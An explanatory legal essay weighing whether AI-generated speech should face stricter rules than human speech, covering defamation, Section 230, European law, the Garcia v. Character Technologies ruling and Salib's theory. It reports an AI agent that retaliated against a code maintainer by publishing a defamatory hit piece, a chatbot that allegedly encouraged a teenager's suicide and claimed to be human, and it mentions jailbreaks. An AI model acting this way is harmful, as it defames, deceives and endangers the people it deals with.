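# Should AI-Generated Speech Be Held to Stricter Standards Than Human Speech?

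## What a stricter standard could mean, and the law it starts from

AI-generated speech is text, images, audio or video that an artificial intelligence system, such as ChatGPT or a voice generator, produces, usually at a person's request. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, can also post it. Like human speech, it can ruin a reputation, cheat a buyer or frighten a neighbor. The rules for such harms developed around human speakers, and courts, legislatures and online platforms must now decide whether to apply them unchanged. Under a parity standard, the same rule applies to a harmful statement whether a person or an AI system produced it. Under an asymmetric standard, AI-generated content faces a different rule from identical human content, usually a stricter one. Many of the disputes arise in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what government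 may do about speech. The main comparison is with European law, which uses a different method.

### One accusation, four routes to a reader

The same false sentence, that the treasurer of a town's youth football club stole from its funds, could reach a resident in at least four ways.

Libel law covers written false statements that damage a person's reputation. It already applies when a neighbor posts such a statement on a local forum, and a court would consider what the neighbor knew or should have checked.

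Or the resident asks a chatbot about the treasurer and gets the sentence as an answer. No person wrote or approved it. It is output, meaning the text, image or sound that an AI system produces before any person has chosen to use it. The only obvious defendant is the provider, the company that builds the system or offers it to the public. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a real dispute of this kind, activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements its AI tools generated.

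The editor of the club newsletter might also print the chatbot's sentence under their own name. This is adoption, which means knowingly presenting AI output as one's own statement. The editor knows that the words came from a chatbot but may not know that they are false. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), thinks a court should treat such a person exactly as it treats a journalist who reprints another journalist's libel. Anyone who repeats a libel can be liable for it, and a central question is whether they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was.

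Finally, an agent might post the accusation without anyone having read it. Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After Shambaugh rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent searched through his past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. At first nobody claimed responsibility, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement that Shambaugh reprinted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. The operator usually gave the agent only five or ten words of guidance, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had switched between models from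 several companies, so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. In a related case of adoption, an Ars Technica reporter covering the incident used quotations that AI had made up, according to The Shamblog.

"AI speech" loosely covers all of these cases. The newsletter editor is a human speaker whose state of mind a court can examine, so a parity standard needs no adjustment there. The chatbot's answer comes from a company whose staff may never have heard of the treasurer, and the agent's post comes from a system whose operator chose not to look. Sunstein finds these situations much harder when the people responsible did not know what the system would produce. A court would then need to ask what exactly they did and whether they were reckless or negligent. For a system that no human manages at all, he compares the question of damages to product liability, legal responsibility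 for harm caused by a defective product, which can apply without proof of intent. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a similar question in August 2026 under the federal hacking law. According to the technology blog Techdirt's summary of the ruling, a person rather than the agent does the "accessing", and the difficulty is working out which person.

### Five places where a rule could be stricter

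A demand for "stricter standards" can mean several things at once, because a rule about speech has several parts. The table uses the neighbor's post as the baseline.

| Part of the rule | The neighbor's forum post | A stricter rule for AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Free-speech law applies | Free-speech law does not apply, and government may regulate the output like any other product |
| Fault requirement | The treasurer must prove at least carelessness | The treasurer need prove only that the statement was false and did harm |
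| Liability and immunity | The neighbor answers for the post; the forum is immune | The provider or the agent's operator answers for it, without immunity |
| Duties before or alongside speech | None | AI labels, safer design, age limits |
| Removal by platforms | The forum applies its general rules | The forum applies special rules to AI posts, or the law orders it to take them down |

A legislature can change one of these without changing the rest. For instance, it could require a label for chatbots while keeping full free-speech coverage and the ordinary fault requirement.

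### What American law already provides

Coverage is the question of whether free-speech law applies to something at all, which is separate from whether a restriction on it is lawful. *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes coverage as the first step in a court's analysis. Spoken and written words, photographs and videos all count as speech, as does some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. A law that restricts only non-expressive conduct may need no more than a rational basis, the most lenient constitutional test. This is why theories that AI output is not speech attract interest: if courts accepted one, government could regulate what chatbots produce almost freely.

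Daniel Lyons, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks AI output easily qualifies for First Amendment protection. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, Lyons (2026) argues that the doctrine requires expression to communicate something but has never required a human author at the moment of utterance. His best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player's choices determine what happens on the screen. However, people wrote those games and their characters' lines, so the case does not quite cover text that nobody wrote.

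Listener rights fill part of that gap. These are people's rights to receive information and ideas, even from a source that has no rights itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and in the *Virginia Pharmacy* case it protected the public's access to drug prices. Sunstein applies the idea to a hypothetical law that forbids AI systems to make negative statements about the president. He argues that the law would be plainly invalid because the people who use AI systems have constitutional rights, even though the systems have none. He is more cautious about the general principle, and says courts have yet to decide whether people have a right to hear from an AI when no human is speaking. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a lawyer at the organization The Future of Free Speech, notes that no court has found that AI programs themselves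 hold free-speech rights.

Speech covered by the First Amendment can still be restricted. The Supreme Court allows government to restrict certain categories of speech because of their content: obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words, true threats, speech integral to crime, and child sexual abuse material. Falsehood by itself is not one of them. In *The Right to Lie with AI*, Stewart and Littau (2026) find strong protection even for false political speech, which they trace to the Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez*. Sunstein writes that speech within the unprotected categories remains unprotected whether it comes from a human being or AI.

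That formula settles less than it seems to, because several of the categories depend on what was in the speaker's mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) sets out the requirements:

- A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- Fraud may require proof that the speaker knew of the falsehood and intended to mislead.
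- Incitement covers only words directed at producing imminent lawless action, and likely to produce it.
- For a true threat, the government must show that the speaker knew others would take the words as threatening violence, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that they would.

A chatbot has no state of mind that a court knows how to examine. If the fault requirement stays as it is, the treasurer may have a weaker claim over the chatbot's answer than over the neighbor's post, even though the words are the same. A court can instead look for knowledge or carelessness among the people at the provider. A legislature can drop the fault requirement and treat the false answer as a product defect, which is a stricter rule than any human speaker faces. Much of the argument over parity is about this choice, because the same rule can be more lenient for machines in practice.

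Government has to act evenhandedly even when it regulates a category of unprotected speech, such as defamation. A local ban on fighting words failed for this reason in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*. The justices objected that the ban covered only words that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion, and so singled out speech by the idea it expressed. A state law that punished only AI-made defamation and left human defamation to the ordinary rules would single out speech by the tool that made it, so it would not obviously have the same flaw. A law that named both AI and a subject, such as elections, would come closer to it.

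Whether a law restricting protected speech survives in court depends largely on which test the court applies. A content-based law regulates speech because of its topic or message. It normally faces strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test in American law, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Governments rarely meet that test. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of music at a park bandshell, serves a purpose unrelated to the message. It gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest and not be substantially broader than that interest requires. A law that favors one viewpoint over another is the least likely to survive, and courts sometimes strike one down without working through either test.

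Most proposals for duties before or alongside speech are designed to fall on the side of this line that courts review more leniently. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to privacy rules, disclosure mandates and content-neutral age checks for chatbots, and strict scrutiny to bans on particular messages, such as those promoting anorexia. This forecast is least certain for labels. A duty to label is a compelled disclosure, and the First Amendment restrains government from dictating speech as well as from forbidding it. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, however, courts apply a more lenient test than intermediate scrutiny when a business must state "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own product. A notice that a customer is talking to software seems a good candidate for that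 test, much more so than a label that a citizen must attach to a political video.

Design duties are harder to classify. A plaintiff may claim that a chatbot lacked safeguards for children, which resembles a claim about a defective product. Lyons argues that if the whole injury comes from what the chatbot's words conveyed, the claim is content-based whatever the plaintiff calls it, and courts should apply strict scrutiny. Sunstein's comparison with product liability does not contradict this, because he was writing about speech that is already unprotected. The dispute is over output that is harmful but lawful, where a person who wrote the same words would usually not be liable.

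The most important statute on liability is Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as an information content provider, so Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for material it helped create.

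The forum that carries the neighbor's post is therefore safe from the treasurer's suit. Whether a chatbot's provider is safe depends on who created the answer, and two rulings that one federal judge issued on the same day in March 2026 show how a court may decide that. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both cases, which concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and Section 230 defeated the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The judge refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta".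 He dismissed *Bouck* in June on separate grounds under federal securities law, so the Section 230 ruling rests on unproven allegations. It is still consistent with the view of an expert quoted in Fortune (2025), who said that the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content" but conceded that no court had definitively settled the point.

This reflects an older distinction between authors and hosts rather than a rule against AI. A newspaper has no Section 230 protection for its own reporters' articles either. The practical stakes are still large, because much of the value of immunity lies in ending a lawsuit early. The Ninth Circuit recently reduced that value for everyone by holding that a service that loses on Section 230 in the trial court cannot appeal immediately (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

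Platforms have the most freedom to adopt an asymmetric standard. The First Amendment binds the government, not private companies, so a forum may ban AI-written posts and keep identical human ones. Its choices about what to carry count as its own expression, and Section 230 also protects good-faith removal of material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. But if a law orders the removal, or an official pressures the forum into it, the government is restricting speech and the tests described above apply.

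### The European method

European courts reach similar questions more directly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and "to receive and impart information and ideas", so its text explicitly covers the listener's interest. The article's coverage is broad, and whether it applies seldom decides a case. Cases usually depend on whether the government can justify the restriction. It must show that a law provides for the restriction, that the restriction pursues one of the aims listed in the article, such as protecting other people's reputation or rights, and that it is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "necessary" as requiring proportionality, which means the interference must answer a pressing social need and go no further than its aim justifies. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights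 sets a similar test.

The Strasbourg court has no fixed tiers of scrutiny, so its judges can weigh the features of a medium directly. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), it called the potential impact of the medium an important factor and observed that broadcasting often has a more immediate and powerful effect than print. A European government could likewise defend a special rule for AI by showing what the technology adds to the harm. The American Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view in *Brown*, holding that the basic principles of free speech do not vary when a new medium appears. An American legislature can still rely on the special dangers of AI, but it has to do so under a test designed without regard to the medium.

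### The arguments on each side

People who favor a stricter standard for AI speech point first to scale. AI can produce false material faster than fact-checkers can answer it and can tailor each message to a particular audience's weaknesses, according to experts cited in The Regulatory Review's *Does the First Amendment Protect AI Generated Speech*. They add that rules based on intent work badly for a system that has none and whose makers may have tried to prevent what it produced. There may also be no accountable speaker. Shambaugh, referring to his own case, calls personalized defamation "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". Vulnerable users, such as children or people in distress, may also rely on a chatbot as they would on a friend, in private, where nobody else can contradict it.

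Those who favor parity argue first from the interests of listeners. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights loses something if the law keeps the answer from her, whoever or whatever composed it. They also say that the treasurer's reputation suffers equally whether the neighbor or the agent wrote the sentence. FIRE, a free-speech organization, says in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that the Constitution contains no exception for artificial intelligence. The case for parity also reflects a fear of government control. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine what AI may tell people. Sunstein gives an example of such control in China's draft rules of 2023, which required AI companies to reflect "socialist core values" and forbade negative statements about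 the nation's leaders.

The last argument for parity is practical, since a rule that depends on who wrote the words needs a way to find out. Shambaugh studied the timing, the prose style and the shape of the apostrophes in his own case. He put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without instruction, 20 percent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human had written the article or prompted it by hand while posing as an AI.

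## The Garcia ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, became the first judge to face the question of whether a chatbot's words count as speech at all, which lawyers call coverage. She declined to hold that they do, at least for the time being. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arose from the death of a 14-year-old boy. Both admirers and critics of the ruling sometimes overstate what it decided.

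### The death of Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

Character.AI is an app on which people exchange messages with chatbots called Characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. Users can create their own by entering a name and a description, but the replies still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. This account comes from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Judge Conway had to take the mother's allegations as true at that stage of the lawsuit, and no jury ever tested them.

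Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with Characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, such as Daenerys Targaryen, and with one presented as a licensed therapist. Some exchanges were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn from his family and left his school basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Character. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys Character about coming home to her. The reply encouraged him, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

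His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied computing power, licensed the company's model and rehired both founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death.

The defendants mainly argued that the chatbot's output was speech users had a right to receive, so the First Amendment barred the whole suit, and that the app was a service and not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims. Clay Calvert, a colleague of Lyons at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), wrote in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the First Amendment argument, because courts had repeatedly thrown out negligence and product claims against media companies, even over a minor's suicide. According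 to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia's lawyers answered that predictive text is not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful.

Applying a parity standard here requires deciding which human to compare the chatbot with. The Constitution strongly protects a novelist whose book deeply affects a troubled teenager, but it gives much less protection to an adult who sends sexual messages to a 14-year-old. Garcia based one of her negligence claims on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer whom the sender has reason to know is under 16. The app resembles a novel in that a company offers it to the public, but it also answers one child at a time, in private.

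### Why the company could rely on its users' rights

Garcia objected that the company could not assert its users' rights. Litigants must normally rely on their own rights, but the Supreme Court has relaxed this rule for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* it let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* it let a lecturer who had given out contraceptives assert unmarried people's right to have them. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could offer its users.

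She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself is not a "person" with constitutional rights, citing a case about a talking cat as precedent. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) had discussed that case before the ruling.

This part of the order helped the company, since listener rights are probably the best ground for protecting words that have no human author. But Conway did not find that the right applied. She called it a "purported First Amendment right", and the company still had to show that there was any speech to receive. An Associated Press report on the First Amendment website of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU) incorrectly said she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech".

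### Why Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech

The defendants quoted an appeals court's remark that "speech is speech", but in Conway's view they had not explained why the words a large language model strings together count as speech. (A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next.) Instead, they compared Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media. Conway accepted that the First Amendment protects games and social media, but she wanted to know how the chatbot was like them. The Supreme Court protected games in *Brown* because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she thought the defendants had not shown that the chatbot's output does the same.

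Garcia also argued that speech requires an intention to express something. The defendants replied that this requirement belongs to the test for conduct, such as burning a flag, and does not apply to words. Conway agreed that the requirement comes from that test, but reasoned that because the test is meant to find conduct that resembles speech, speech itself must be expressive too.

To decide whether the output was expressive, she turned to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The majority said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote a separate opinion about automation. If a platform's staff decide to exclude a certain view and write an algorithm to find it, she said, the algorithm carries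 out their expressive choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to determine which posts are hateful. She left open whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case.

Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like these doubtful cases "at this stage of the litigation", so she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

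This is the weakest step in the order. Barrett was writing only for herself, about software that sorts other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes sentences that a reader can understand. She was also considering the platform's own right to speak. Conway had just allowed the company to rely on its users' right to listen, and she did not explain why that right should depend on an expressive choice by someone at the company. *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda from abroad, protected American readers without asking whether the senders had any rights. But people had written that propaganda, so *Lamont* does not settle the question in the company's favor.

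### How far the app was a product

Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies in Florida only to a "product". The legal guide that the state's courts follow lists examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Conway cited decisions that rejected such claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing.

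Apps are harder to classify, and courts have split over social media platforms. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

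Several of Garcia's complaints are clearly about design. The company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. It could have fixed all of this without dictating any particular sentence. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also described a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", a feature that engineers could also limit.

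The complaint about human mannerisms is harder because these are design choices that users encounter as words. According to the lawsuit, Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", and often insisted they were real people when asked. Conway acknowledged that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the design defects had made them possible. Taken far enough, that reasoning would remove the distinction she had just drawn, because every harmful message reaches its reader through some design. It would also conflict with Lyons's view that a claim is about content if the whole injury came from what the words conveyed.

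Still, the product ruling does not single out AI. Conway treated Character.AI much as the Florida court had treated Lyft's app, which has no chatbot persona. The standard is stricter only in comparison with the one for people. A human friend who sends a teenager the same messages may be sued for negligence or prosecuted, but cannot be sued under product liability law.

### What Conway left undecided

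Conway's order, signed on May 20 and filed the next day, ruled on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Conway let nearly all the claims continue, including those against Google. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present during the alleged conduct.

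She did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and she could have concluded later, with more evidence and better argument, that it is speech. Nor did she find that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. She did not address what would follow if the output were speech, such as which level of scrutiny a court should apply to Garcia's claims. Section 230 plays no part in the order.

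Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) and said that Conway had rejected the defendants' faulty reasoning and focused on the core issue of whether the model was a defective product. Eric Goldman, a law professor critical of the ruling, warned against reading much into such early victories in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He suggested that they might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how their cases will end, though he also thought the lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry.

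### Does speech need someone who chose the words?

Critics say that precedent does not require the expressive human being Conway looked for. Calvert, in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), said the ruling "misses the mark". Lyons calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest". He says a court that insists on one can choose among the user who writes the prompts, the developer who selects the training material and the platform that publishes the result. But he thinks a court doesn't need to find one, because courts have protected computer code, recipes and instruction manuals for the information they convey. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court treated code as speech even though its main purpose was to make a machine do something. Lyons also finds it strange that the law might protect a silent gesture, such as wearing an armband, but not sentences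 written in answer to a question.

FIRE argues that the order departs from a well-established tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Others worry more about what government could do if the court's doubts became law. An advocate of protecting chatbot output, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, said nothing would then stop a government from requiring chatbots to recognize only two genders.

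The reply is that all these precedents, like *Brown*, involved human authors. Programmers wrote the code in *Corley*, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Sewell read. In *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Navaroli (2026) supports this view with a 2021 article by the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that a language model combines words by probability, without communicative intent. She also quotes Meetali Jain, whose organization brought Garcia's suit. Jain distinguishes words from speech and thinks that only speech deserves protection. Some scholars have developed this reply into general theories of coverage.

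According to Garcia's complaint, Google employees had raised a concern from the same 2021 article before Character.AI existed, that people may read too much meaning into a model's text because they are used to text having a human author. Garcia's side argues that this is how the app misled a child. Defenders of listener rights can use the same tendency to argue for protection, since text that a reader finds meaningful can inform or persuade whether or not anyone meant it. The critics are right that the Supreme Court has never required a human author for speech to be protected, but it has also never had to decide a case without one, so its precedents don't settle the question.

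### No appeal, and no clear successor

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. In June 2025, outside groups urged the courts to allow one anyway, in FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and in the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

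A trial judge's order does not bind other judges, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have directly followed, limited or rejected Conway's reasoning on chatbot output. The nearest ruling concerns one of Barrett's other questions. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized the result for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. But a feed selects posts that people have written, so a judge who accepts the mirror comparison would still have to decide whether it applies to a chatbot that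 composes new sentences.

Other judges have ruled in AI cases without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT go ahead because parallel state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend a Minnesota law against AI "nudification" tools because the AI company xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. He left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

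The argument has continued in new lawsuits. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) describes a suit over the suicide of a user of Google's Gemini chatbot, in which the plaintiffs say that its outputs "are not speech at all". In a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

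## The proposal to leave AI output outside free-speech protection

Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's words are speech. Some legal scholars think courts should answer no for AI output in general, not only in lawsuits over a death. The fullest argument is in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety. He accepts that a chatbot's answers can be funny, thoughtful or even profound, but argues that they are not the protected speech of anyone who holds constitutional rights. The title slightly overstates his conclusion, since he would leave AI output some First Amendment protection, though much less than human speech gets.

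### Why Salib thinks safety law needs this result

Salib starts from the danger that an AI system could help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. With older software, a legislature could have told programmers which rules to write. But nobody writes the rules of a large language model. Training produces them as billions of numerical settings that even specialists cannot fully interpret, so regulators cannot certify a model as safe by reading them. They have to prompt the model, examine its answers and attach legal consequences to the dangerous ones, such as liability for each answer or a ban on releasing the model.

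A law against dangerous AI output restricts text because of its content, so strict scrutiny applies if that text is protected speech. Salib concedes that a ban on instructions for VX, a nerve agent, might survive. He doubts that so narrow a ban would achieve much, because users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaking). If a model readily explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, someone may soon get it to explain VX, so he wants the law to cover those less dangerous instructions too. A court applying strict scrutiny might reject that safety margin as broader than necessary. The legal standard for incitement would suit regulators even less. It requires intent and imminent lawless action, but safety testing before release happens long before any harm, and the testers intend none.

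On this account, safety regulators need to be able to act on answers that come close to dangerous ones. Salib's theory covers far more than that, including poems and answers about elections, and most criticism of it is about this breadth.

### The argument in five steps

1. **Protected speech has to come from someone with rights.** Courts often ask whose speech something is. They distinguish, for example, between a cable company's own messages and the broadcasts that the law requires it to carry.

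2. **The output is not the speech of the people who built the model.** A game designer with a message works hard to make the game convey it. Salib's example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. AI developers want the opposite, a system that can say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which its engineers presumably have nothing to say. Further training can give a model general values, but parents who teach a child to be kind are not speaking when the child says she loves her aunt.

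3. **It is not the user's speech either.** Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem gets the recipe wrong. The mistake is Betty's. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the poem is in Amber's position. If she then posts it, she has adopted it and it becomes her speech, but a rule about what models may generate would not stop her from posting what she already has.

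4. **It is not protected as the model's own speech.** Salib does not deny that a model might speak. He points out that the Constitution gives no rights to animals or to foreigners abroad, however much they have to say. A Belgian in Belgium has opinions and no First Amendment rights.

5. **It is not the company's speech.** Corporations have speech rights so that people do not lose theirs by acting through a company. If nobody at the company could claim the output as personal speech, the company cannot claim it.

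### The weaker protection he would allow

Salib offers two ways to classify AI output. One treats it as speech by a speaker without rights, so only the listener has a claim. His main precedent is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognized the Americans' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and a substantial reason was enough to override the journalists' interest in hearing them.

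Sunstein dismisses *Kleindienst* as an immigration case with little bearing on listeners in general. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport a union organizer over communist publications and lost. That was also an immigration case, but the organizer was already in the United States and so had his own speech rights.

This is a good reply to Sunstein, but *Lamont* remains a problem. Foreigners abroad wrote the propaganda in that case, and the American reader still won. Salib says the case was about privacy, because the law made readers reveal their interest in communist material by sending in a postcard to get their mail. But in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) quotes the Court's description of the postcard as a limit on "the addressee's First Amendment rights". Barthold has an awkward precedent too, *Kleindienst*,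 which he calls "a wash" and leaves out of his long list of cases on the right to receive information.

Salib's other classification treats output as a tool for producing speech, like paper or a loudspeaker, and would subject rules on it to intermediate scrutiny. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law that restricted where adult cinemas could open. The law referred to what the films showed, but it aimed to prevent crime. A rule against weapons recipes, he argues, likewise refers to content but aims to prevent deaths. The comparison is strained because a weapons recipe does harm when somebody reads and follows it, whereas the city was worried about the neighborhood, not about what audiences learned. The cinemas could also show the same films in another part of town.

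Either classification would make a large difference to a football club treasurer whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft. Courts require proof of fault in defamation cases partly to avoid deterring valuable speech that is close to falsehood. Salib argues that this reason does not apply when the speaker has no rights to protect. A legislature could then penalize false output without requiring proof of what anyone at the company knew.

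### Certainty and intent as grounds for exclusion

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a similar result from a different premise in a 2025 *Stanford Law Review* article. They rely on what they call "speech certainty". According to Branum's summary in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026), machine output lacks speech certainty because no human speaker knows what a model will say as it says it.

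Austin and Levy's argument has the advantage of avoiding any debate about machine minds. It assumes that a speaker must know the content at the moment of expression, but art offers counterexamples. Barthold mentions Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where the paint would land. A defender could reply that Pollock saw the canvas before anyone exhibited it, while a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user. But the argument concerns only what speakers know, so someone who bases protection on the interests of readers can accept everything Austin and Levy observe about AI and still reject their conclusion.

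In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue that AI output is not speech because a model has no intent and means nothing by the text it predicts. They conclude that users therefore have at most a weak right to receive it. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas, and his co-authors are researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

Atkinson and colleagues limit their claim to large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They say output might count as speech if a developer directed a model to produce something particular, but adding a minor filter would not be enough. They also respond to an argument based on cases that protect computer code. In *Bernstein* and *Junger*, around the turn of the century, appeals courts protected encryption code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. Even then, the *Junger* court applied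 only intermediate scrutiny, because the law was concerned with what the code did. Atkinson and colleagues add that a trained model is not code in any case.

Salib considers the strongest version of the claim that models merely recombine their training data disproved, because models form generalizations and solve problems that the data did not contain. He also thinks nobody can say with confidence whether a model has experiences. His own theory does not depend on the answer to either question, so it is easier to defend than one that requires courts to decide what a machine intends.

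The argument from intent is weakest where it infers that a text has no listener because no one intended to communicate through it. Readers value a text for what they can learn from it. Barthold quotes the Supreme Court, which said in a case about pharmacy records that facts are "the beginning point" for much of the most essential speech.

### The case for coverage

Supporters of coverage make separate arguments for the provider, the reader and the user. Salib reports that the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, with Peter Henderson, argued in 2023 that AI output will often be its creators' speech, and that as a tool for speaking it deserves full protection, like the internet. Volokh develops the case alone in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), where he relies most on the argument for readers.

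Volokh gives the example of a law restricting AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would deprive people of arguments they might have found persuasive, regardless of who or what composed them. He also points out that courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet Americans plainly have a protected interest in reading Aristotle or Machiavelli.

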